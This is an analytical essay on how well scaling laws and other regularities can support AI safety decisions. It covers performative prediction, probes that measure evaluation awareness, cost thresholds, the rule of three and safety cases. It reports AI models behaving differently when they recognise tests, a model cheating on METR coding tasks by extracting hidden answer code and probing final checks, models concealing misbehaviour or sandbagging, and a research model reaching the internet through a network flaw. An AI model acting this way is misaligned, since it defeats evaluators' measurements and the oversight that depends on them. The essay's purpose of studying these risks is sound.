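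The best-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that British wages since 1861 had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar pattern for American prices, and some concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1969 the United States had 3.5% unemployment and about 5.5% inflation. By 1975 both had risen, to 8.5% and about 9%.

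A common explanation is that inflation also depends on how much inflation people expect:

$$\pi = \pi^e - a(u - u^*)$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, $u$ is unemployment, and $u^*$ is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches expectations. Suppose $a = 0.5$, $u^* = 6\%$ and people expect 2% inflation. A government that pushes unemployment down to 4% gets 3% inflation. Once people expect 3%, keeping unemployment at 4% brings 4% inflation, and once they expect 4%, it brings 5%. An economist who had fitted the curve while expectations stayed at 2% would have forecast 3% every year.

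Robert Lucas generalised the point in 1976. He argued that the constants in such fitted relations depend on the policy in force, because people adjust their behaviour to it. Constants fitted under one policy therefore can't predict the effects of another. This is Woodward's distinction between relations that hold when people only observe and relations that still hold when they intervene. A developer who starts releasing only models that pass an honesty test has changed the policy, which may change the relation between test results and real honesty.

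### When a public forecast can still be right

Morgenstern's pessimism went too far. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can come true even though it affects the outcome, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version, $R(\hat{y})$ is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast $\hat{y}$, and both lie between 0 and 1. A correct forecast is one for which

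$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$$

If $R$ is continuous (has no jumps), at least one such forecast must exist. An unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, and each point where $R$ meets the diagonal is a correct forecast.

Even if some forecast stays correct after people react to it, repeatedly updating the forecast may not find it. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the number of cars on a road, and some drivers avoid the road if the forecast is high. With a forecast of $f$ cars, $900 - 0.5f$ turn up. The service uses each count as its next forecast. If it first forecasts 800, 500 cars come. It then forecasts 500 and gets 650, forecasts 650 and gets 575, and gradually settles at the correct forecast of 600. If drivers react more strongly, so that $1500 - 1.5f$ cars turn up, 600 is still correct. But a service that starts at 700 gets 450, then forecasts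 450 and gets 825, and moves further from 600 each time.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general condition for this kind of process to settle. They define the performative risk of a predictor with parameters $\theta$ as its average loss on the data that appear after people start using it:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

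In ordinary machine learning the distribution $D$ of the data $Z$ is fixed. Here it depends on $\theta$, so changing the predictor changes both its answers and the cases it must get right. Retraining it repeatedly on the latest data is sure to settle if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the predictor, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a single forecast with squared error, $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, so the response must be less than one for one. The two groups of drivers have responses of 0.5 and 1.5.

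Perdomo and colleagues also describe a case where the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half. No forecast is correct, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors think that real social responses are rarely smooth enough for the 1954 result to apply.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found that a forecaster can get around jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. There is always a way to do this that makes the forecasts right on average, and the forecaster can find it efficiently. But the forecasts may be useless. If forecasting a 50% chance for everyone leads to half of them succeeding, the forecast is accurate but doesn't help identify who will succeed.

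These results assume that the forecaster eventually sees what happened. A traffic service can count cars, but users often can't tell that a model has deceived them, so a developer who forecasts deception may never learn the real rate. Without it, retraining can't correct the forecast's errors.

### How recognising tests could bend a curve

Consider again the developer who measured deception in five models of increasing size. Suppose all five would deceive users in 1% of ordinary conversations but behave honestly whenever they recognise a test. If $r$ is the real rate and $q$ is the share of tests a model recognises, the measured rate is

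$$m = r(1 - q)$$

If the models recognise 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the tests, the measured rates are 1%, 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2%. The points lie on a straight line, and the next one would be zero. The developer would conclude that larger models are more honest, although their honesty in real use has not changed. If all the models recognised the same share of the tests, the trend would have the right shape, but the measured rates would be too low.

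A developer who knew $q$ could correct for it with $r = m/(1-q)$. The corrected rate is very sensitive to $q$ when recognition is common. With a measured rate of 0.2%, a $q$ of 80% implies a real rate of 1%, and a $q$ of 98% implies 10%. A reliable law for how $q$ grows with model size would therefore help correct other safety regularities. One group of researchers thought they had found something like it.

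### The claimed scaling law for evaluation awareness

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. They tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and said the law would help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

They did not ask the models whether they were being tested. They used linear probes, which look for a property in a model's activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes a prompt. First they ran 203 pairs of prompts through each model, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. For each layer they calculated the difference between the average activations,

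$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{test}} - \bar{a}_{\text{use}}$$

and then scored new prompts by how far their activations point in the direction of $v$. They applied this to 400 prompts from a separate dataset, half of them typical of tests and half of ordinary use.

AUROC, the measure of probe quality, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues found the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and plotted that distance against model size. The distance can never exceed 0.5, so a rising power law cannot hold at every model size, even if it fits the smaller models well.

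They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of unusual results, which they linked to reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that awareness in Qwen did not rise with model size. Outside Qwen, the paper names only ten models (five Gemma 3, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS), so the total of 15 may include Qwen models. Among those ten, only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes from which to judge a trend.

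In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (June 2026), Manek repeated the measurement on 11 models, with more sizes per family. He also asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts came from a test.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | AUROC at best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
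| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen 2.5, and declines in Gemma 2. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.024, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be due to chance. The drop in Qwen from 3 to 7 billion parameters is four times the standard error, and the decline in Gemma 2 is larger still.

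Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the 400 prompts. He gave each model the first 60% of a prompt and compared its continuation with the real one. He also measured how predictable the prompts were for the model, relative to similar prompts. Neither check showed signs of memorisation in any family. Models may still have learned about AI testing in general from their training text.

Chaudhary's study covers a wider range of sizes and can show that larger models tend to score higher across families, but it can't separate the effect of size from other differences between those families. Manek's study can show how the measure changes with size within a family, but only up to 32 billion parameters. He tested Gemma 2 rather than Gemma 3, so his results do not contradict the five Gemma 3 points. They do rule out a scaling law that holds for every family, so a developer relying on a scaling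 law would not know in advance whether a new model would follow it.

### What the probes detect

Both studies may also have measured something other than awareness. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, using benchmark questions and ordinary chats. When ordinary requests were rewritten as exam-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests, so it was detecting the exam format. Another probe, trained on examples in which format and purpose varied separately, misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational tests. Chaudhary and Manek built their probes from different prompts, so this result does not show that theirs fail in the same way.

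The cues a model uses to recognise a test may also change with its size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models rely on the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reason about the context. A single curve of evaluation awareness against model size would combine these two mechanisms, which is a reason to doubt that the trend would continue in larger models, as with the two kinds of turbulence in a tokamak.

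Training seems to matter more than size for a model's ability to recognize a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the AUROC, while instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions and good answers, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. The best model scored 0.714, below the human figure of 0.819.

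*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) followed Olmo3-32B through its training. A second model graded how clearly Olmo3-32B's answers showed that it believed it was being tested. The share of answers with any such sign rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 6.1% at the end of training. But nearly all of the increase was in the "weak or ambiguous" category, and clear signs fell from 0.5% to 0.1%. Across six models, how strongly the probe reacted to a prompt barely predicted whether the answer mentioned a test.

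### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so evaluation awareness alone does not show reactivity. Nayan and colleagues measured behaviour directly by giving 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

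The models were slightly safer when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader. This counts against both the simple worry that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere and the paper's claim that benchmark scores overstate how safely a model will behave. If anything, a test with plain prompts would have made these models look less safe than they were. The average also hides large differences. One model's compliance rate rose 30 percentage points when the prompt called the requests hypothetical, and another's fell 44 points under one of the other framings.

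The result also depends on how the researchers judge the answers. A language-model judge found 21 significant effects in 140 comparisons, but a simple keyword search found only one. Nayan and colleagues repeated identical harmless prompts to measure noise, and the average difference was only 0.14 percentage points, so noise does not explain the effects.

A comparison of six measures related to evaluation awareness found only one significant correlation among 15 pairs. Models that were better at telling tests from real conversations were *less* affected by how a harmful request was framed. Most of the models were small and open, and larger ones that reason about their situation may behave differently. But a developer can't currently use a model's awareness to estimate how much it reacts to being measured.

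High awareness of being tested can still stop a test from being useful. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also respond to the way a test is scored. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it completes half the time. According to Transformer, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In June METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to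 find out the final checks.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. The trend in time horizons is one of the regularities people use to forecast AI progress, and its latest point depends mostly on the rule for scoring cheating. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for the wrong skill. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removes several of the longest and most informative tasks.

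METR did not treat any of these numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly from other benchmark scores and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR relied on this trend because the model's behavior had made the measurement unreliable. This is reasonable for one model, but if evaluators did it repeatedly, the trend would increasingly be based on its own extrapolations instead of new measurements.

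METR also warned that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Researchers have already observed models that conceal misbehaviour or try to get around oversight. A falling rate of observed misbehaviour could therefore mean that models misbehave less or that they hide it better, and the curve alone can't distinguish the two. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

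### Which regularities are most exposed

How vulnerable a regularity is to the model's response depends on whether the model can affect the measurement and whether training or selection favors models that do. The ranking below is a rough judgement.

| Regularity | How the model could affect the measurement | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | By predicting text badly, which training corrects | Little |
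| Internal measures, such as the learning coefficient $\lambda$ | By changing its weights, if developers train against the measure | Little so far |
| Ability on short benchmark questions | By exploiting the scoring or underperforming on purpose | Moderate |
| Misbehaviour in replayed conversations | By noticing the replay | Moderate |
| Time horizons on long tasks | By cheating, with more opportunities in longer tasks | High |
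| Stated values and tested honesty | By giving the answer that testers seem to want | Very high |

Forecasts of pretraining loss need almost no correction for the model's response to being measured. Regularities about models' dispositions are the most vulnerable to this effect, including Canale's results on alignment burden, which are based on the written answers that models prefer.

### Realistic tests and internal measurements

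One response is to make tests that models can't recognise. OpenAI's replayed conversations came close, since GPT-5.2 called them tests about as often as it called real conversations tests. In Manek's results for the larger Qwen models, the probe worked best in the first few layers, which suggests that cues are available before the model has reasoned much about the task. He concludes that making the questions harder may not hide a test, and that the questions need to look authentic.

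Singh and Chaudhary tried removing the cues from the prompts and suppressing the model's internal signal. Together, the two methods changed the behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that had strongly triggered evaluation awareness, more than either did alone, but the behaviour stayed the same on more than a quarter of them. And, as Soares argued, no test can offer a model real power.

Researchers can also measure the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Nayan and colleagues reworded test questions so that one model's accuracy in recognising tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Across all the rewordings, a probe of the internal activity still separated tests from ordinary use almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Heidari and colleagues showed that such signals can affect what a model writes, because pushing a model's activations in the direction associated with tests made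 it mention being tested more often.

Internal measurements can also fail. Devbunova's first probe detected format, and neither of her probes classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test. Goodhart's law applies too, because a developer who trains models until a probe stops reacting may only train them to hide the signal from it. For much the same reason, METR praised OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning.

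### Measuring the reaction itself

Developers can also treat reactivity as one more quantity to measure. Nayan and colleagues define a Safety Validity Gap as the difference in some safety score $S$ between two versions of the same request, $c_1$ and $c_2$, one of which looks more like a test:

$$\text{SVG} = |S_{c_1} - S_{c_2}|$$

If a model answers honestly 99% of the time in the test-like version and 94% in the other, the gap is 5 percentage points. Nayan and colleagues recommend reporting the gap's direction as well as its size, and repeating identical prompts to see how large a gap noise alone produces. Measuring the gap across several models could show whether reactivity changes regularly with model size or training. If it did, a developer could correct a forecast for it, roughly as the power law for evaluation awareness had seemed to allow.

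The method fails if the model recognises both versions as tests, because the gap would then be zero, just as it would be for a model that never reacts to tests. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the developer has separate evidence that the model took the more ordinary version as real, for example from a comparison with real conversations or a probe that does not depend on format.

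## How reliable a prediction each safety decision needs

Even if a developer could correct a forecast for the model's reaction to tests, some error would remain. How much error is acceptable depends on the decision, because mistakes are far more serious in some decisions than in others.

### The cost-ratio threshold

Suppose a safeguard costs $C$ and prevents a loss $H$ that would otherwise happen with probability $p$. Skipping the safeguard costs $pH$ on average, so the safeguard is worth taking when

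$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the safeguard prevents only half of such losses, the threshold doubles.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. Suppose $H$ is a billion dollars and an extra review before a release costs 100,000 dollars. Then $C/H$ is 1/10,000, or 100 in a million. Suppose also that the forecast of $p$ may be 21 times too low, like OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4.

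| Forecast (in a million) | Probability if the forecast is 21 times too low | Is the review worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | No, either way |
| 20 | 420 | Depends on the error |
| 200 | 4,200 | Yes, either way |

After allowing for the error, a forecast supports skipping the review only if it is below about 5 in a million. A forecast of 1 in a million is low enough, but 20 in a million is not, although it is also below the threshold. A crude forecast can therefore be enough to make a decision if it is far enough from the threshold.

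This caution may be justified even though a factor of 21 was the worst of the 20 errors, because the average ratio of the real rate to the forecast depends heavily on rare, very large errors. If the other 19 forecasts had been exactly right, that ratio would have averaged two. A forecast of 20 in a million would then mean a real rate of about 40 in a million, and skipping the review would be cheaper on average. But if one forecast in 200 were 2,000 times too low, that alone would add about 10 to the average ratio, and the review would be worth its cost. Twenty forecasts are too few to show whether such errors happen. They also concerned misbehaviour in chats, and forecasts of billion-dollar losses may be less accurate.

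The rule gives no useful answer if $H$ has no limit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. $C/H$ would then be zero, and any chance of catastrophe would justify any safeguard, including never building the system. They suggest the principle from British safety regulation that a risk should be made "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for the risk may stop reducing it once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. If that means a safeguard must cost ten times $pH$ before anyone may skip it, the threshold in the example falls from 100 in a million to 10 in a million. Applying the principle still requires a forecast of $p$ and a decision about what counts as grossly disproportionate.

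### What a clean test record can show

Developers often support a low forecast with tests that found nothing. If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

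If a type of failure never appears in n independent conversations, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. OpenAI's study of deployment simulation covered about 1.3 million conversations. If none of them had contained a given type of failure, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3 in a million, or about 2,300 failures in a billion conversations. This assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles.

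For a catastrophic loss, the requirement is much stricter, because the threshold applies to the release as a whole. Suppose one bad conversation could cause the billion-dollar loss. To keep the total chance below 1 in 10,000 over a billion conversations, the rate of bad conversations must be below 1 in 10 trillion. Showing this by testing would take 30 trillion conversations without a bad one, about 23 million times as many as OpenAI's study covered.

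Software engineers reached this conclusion decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

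In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined two ways to avoid the excessive testing needed to confirm very low failure rates. The first was to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs and extend it, which is the same idea as extrapolating a training regularity. They found that this still required excessive testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version's error would matter only if the others failed too. This works only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can confirm by experiment at such low rates.

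In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that the most demanding reliability requirements were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and more often beyond what they could demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that an international standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, although the standard also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

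Testing can support more modest claims. About 30,000 representative conversations without a failure would show that the failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, which may be enough for a mistake such as a wrong answer about a refund.

### Alarms and assurances

A developer can use a regularity as an alarm, which is a reason to add a safeguard, or as an assurance, which is a reason to leave one out. A false alarm causes a loss of $C$ and a false assurance causes a much larger loss of $H$, so an assurance has to be much more accurate.

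With $C/H$ at 1/10,000, an alarm is worth acting on even if only one in a thousand is real. An assurance that is wrong one time in a thousand is not good enough, because the chance of loss is still ten times the threshold. A regularity can therefore be useful as an alarm but far too unreliable as an assurance. Some regularities are also biased in a way that suits alarms. For example, under certain assumptions, any error in Canale's exponents makes them too low. Concealment also mainly weakens assurances, because a model that hides its misbehaviour can produce a clean record, but the developer still learns something if the model is caught.

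An alarm needs to be more reliable when the response to it is expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and it later cited the competitive cost as a reason for common standards. If a stop costs $100 million and might prevent a $1 billion loss, at least one alarm in ten must be real to justify stopping. Staff who have stopped work for several false alarms may also hesitate at the next one.

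The larger danger is that people treat the absence of an alarm as an assurance of safety. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards are not ready. In practice, a developer whose tests do not show X will usually go ahead without Y, and so relies on the tests as an assurance that the model lacks X.

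OpenAI partly guards against this. Its governance framework treats the abilities that testers draw out of a model as a lower bound on what users might get from it. The company has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Under this approach, the developer has to show that the ability is absent, which takes stronger evidence.

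Google sets its early warning thresholds below the dangerous level of capability. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed one for help with cyberattacks (Newman, Raman and colleagues, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, 2025). The gap works as a safety margin, like those on boilers, only if developers use the time it gives them.

### Six decisions in order of need

The table puts six decisions in rough order of how reliable a forecast they need, from least to most.

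| Decision | Cost of a wrong forecast | Can the developer undo it? | Regularity available |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to run tests | A dangerous change goes unnoticed for a while | Yes, by testing again before release | Scaling laws, order of stages |
| Choice of training data | A wasted run or a flawed model | Yes, by retraining, if someone notices | Rules of thumb about fine-tuning and poisoning |
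| Limited release | Harm through a few customers | Mostly, by withdrawing access | Rates in replayed conversations |
| Wide release | Harm multiplied by a very large number of users | Partly, but nobody can recall published weights | The same rates, and forecasts of rare failures |
| Starting a frontier reinforcement-learning run | A model acts outside its test environment | The run, yes, but not what the model has done outside | Curves for scores, recurrence of reward hacking |
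| Handing AI research to AI | People lose control over later models | Perhaps not | None measured |

**When to run tests.** According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute also counts gains from better algorithms. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defends frequent tests by pointing to in-context learning, a broader ability supported by induction heads, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Tests at every doubling would catch such a change at least twice as it emerged, while tests at every fourfold increase might catch it only once.

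One ability is weak evidence for how far apart to space the tests, but a mistake in spacing would lead to a few unnecessary tests or one late one. Deciding what should trigger the tests is a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning sometimes let the company improve a model without a major new training run. A schedule based only on training compute could miss those improvements, and OpenAI has built automated tests that it can run more often.

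**Choice of training data.** Developers can usually discard a bad model and train another, so rules that only flag suspicious data are useful. Hidden backdoors are an exception, because a developer who cannot find a fault will not know to retrain. In Canale's experiment, safety training without the trigger usually left the backdoor in place. Developers therefore need more reliable evidence when choosing data from untrusted sources than when choosing among their company's own files.

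**Limited and wide release.** Suppose the true rate of a failure is 2.3 in a million, the highest rate consistent with finding no failures in 1.3 million conversations. A limited release with 10,000 conversations would probably have no failures (0.02 on average), while a release with a billion conversations would have about 2,300. The same evidence can therefore justify a limited release but not a wide one. A limited release also gives the developer data on real use of the new model, which extends the measured range before the wider release.

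Stopping a release may need a much less precise prediction. In September, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive in tests than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). The comparison with the previous model was enough to raise an alarm, so OpenAI did not need to know how often either behavior would occur in use.

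**Starting a frontier reinforcement-learning run.** Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training and evaluations. This was sensible, but it relied on extrapolating behaviour from smaller runs to a larger one. The scaling curves for reinforcement learning forecast a model's scores but not what it might do to get them.

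A model can cause harm before release. On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI used a network configuration flaw to get limited access to the internet. The company has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, which limits what the model does next but does not undo an intrusion. A developer deciding on a training run also has to forecast the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet, though someone could reasonably rank wide release higher because it reaches far more people.

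The cost rule also gives the minimum probability of loss that would justify a given expense. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. If that extra compute cost $20 million, and the monitoring's only purpose were to prevent a $1 billion loss, the spending would make sense only if the chance of the loss were above 2%.

**Handing AI research to AI.** If AI systems designed their own successors without human direction, an undetected fault in one model could affect all the later ones. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as writing that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. No one has measured how alignment changes over several such generations, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

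Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also argues that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself. His estimate is a judgement, but even if it were 500 times too high, the true probability would still be ten times the threshold in the worked example. So people who disagree widely about the probability can still agree on cheap safeguards. The disagreement matters much more for expensive ones, such as slowing down the whole industry.

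### Thresholds based on compute and loss

Some rules use a regularity directly as a trigger for regulation. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. By the approximation $C \approx 6NT$, where $C$ is the number of training operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

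Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor measure of danger because its relation to risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. The history of scaling laws supports her. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most measures with about the same compute, and post-training or longer reasoning can add abilities without adding to pretraining compute. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but argued against using compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

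A compute threshold seems justified as a trigger for further testing. This use assumes only that more compute tends to produce more capable models, which is among the best-supported regularities in the field. If the threshold flags a model unnecessarily, the developer does some extra testing and paperwork. But being below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe, and the threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute.

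In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds based on something closer to ability than compute is. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss $L$. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A better training method lowers perplexity even when compute stays the same, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training more efficiently.

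Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The scaling curve is also so flat that a small difference in the test text could hide a large difference in compute between two models.

Like the loss, perplexity reveals almost nothing about rare dispositions. Developers could use it to decide when to look for danger, but not to determine whether they had found it all. OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this because its criterion for crossing the first threshold is whether developers can reliably monitor the model, which OpenAI says gets harder as abilities grow.

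### What company frameworks ask for

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of dangerous ability. It requires safeguards before deployment at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. The framework covers harms that are severe and either instantaneous or irremediable, so its strictest requirements apply where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

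OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it formally, which is understandable because nobody can enforce a threshold on something they can't measure. But in 2025, the abilities that did not yet meet the criteria for formal tracking included sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards. Both could make the other measurements wrong.

Other companies have divided the work differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which trigger a response plan, with Anthropic's commitment to make an affirmative case that it has reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels.

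Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the new version rests on flexibility and a "strong argument", and he sees little in it that would bind the company. He does value the risk reports that Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. A flexible standard suits a field where measurements keep changing, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has met it.

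### Safety cases

In a safety case, developers use evidence to argue, step by step, that the risk of using their system for a specific purpose in a specific setting is acceptably low. Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions about developing and deploying AI systems.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Regularities help most with the first, because developers can often forecast average abilities, although this argument stops working as models improve. Developers can test control measures by attacking them. Arguing that a system is trustworthy requires forecasting its dispositions,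 where regularities are weakest, and relying on AI advisers requires first showing that the advisers are trustworthy.

OpenAI's September guidelines call safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests, with set levels that would block a run. It also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

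Mowshowitz calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the guidelines rely on enumerating risks. He also wants any attempt at misaligned behaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. A statistical reason to agree is that counting attempts gives developers more events from which to estimate a rate, about a hundred times as many if a safeguard stops 99 attempts in 100.

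By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection whose importance changes between training and deployment. During training, when alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and monitoring. It now believes that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. As models gain wider access in deployment, it relies more on their alignment and on system-level controls.

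This is a reasonable way to manage poor forecasts, because it relies least on a model's alignment when that alignment is least known. But Butler and Finelli's doubt about independence also applies to the layers. If each of four layers failed independently in 1% of runs, all four would fail together in one run in 100 million. If the model were capable enough to defeat all four in one run in a thousand, the combined failure rate would be at least 100,000 times higher. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this.

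Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI safety cases has adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They argue that too many proposals justify a release by showing that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. A proper case would cover a system from the start of development to retirement. It would identify the hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each, record what the developer did to reduce them, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk.

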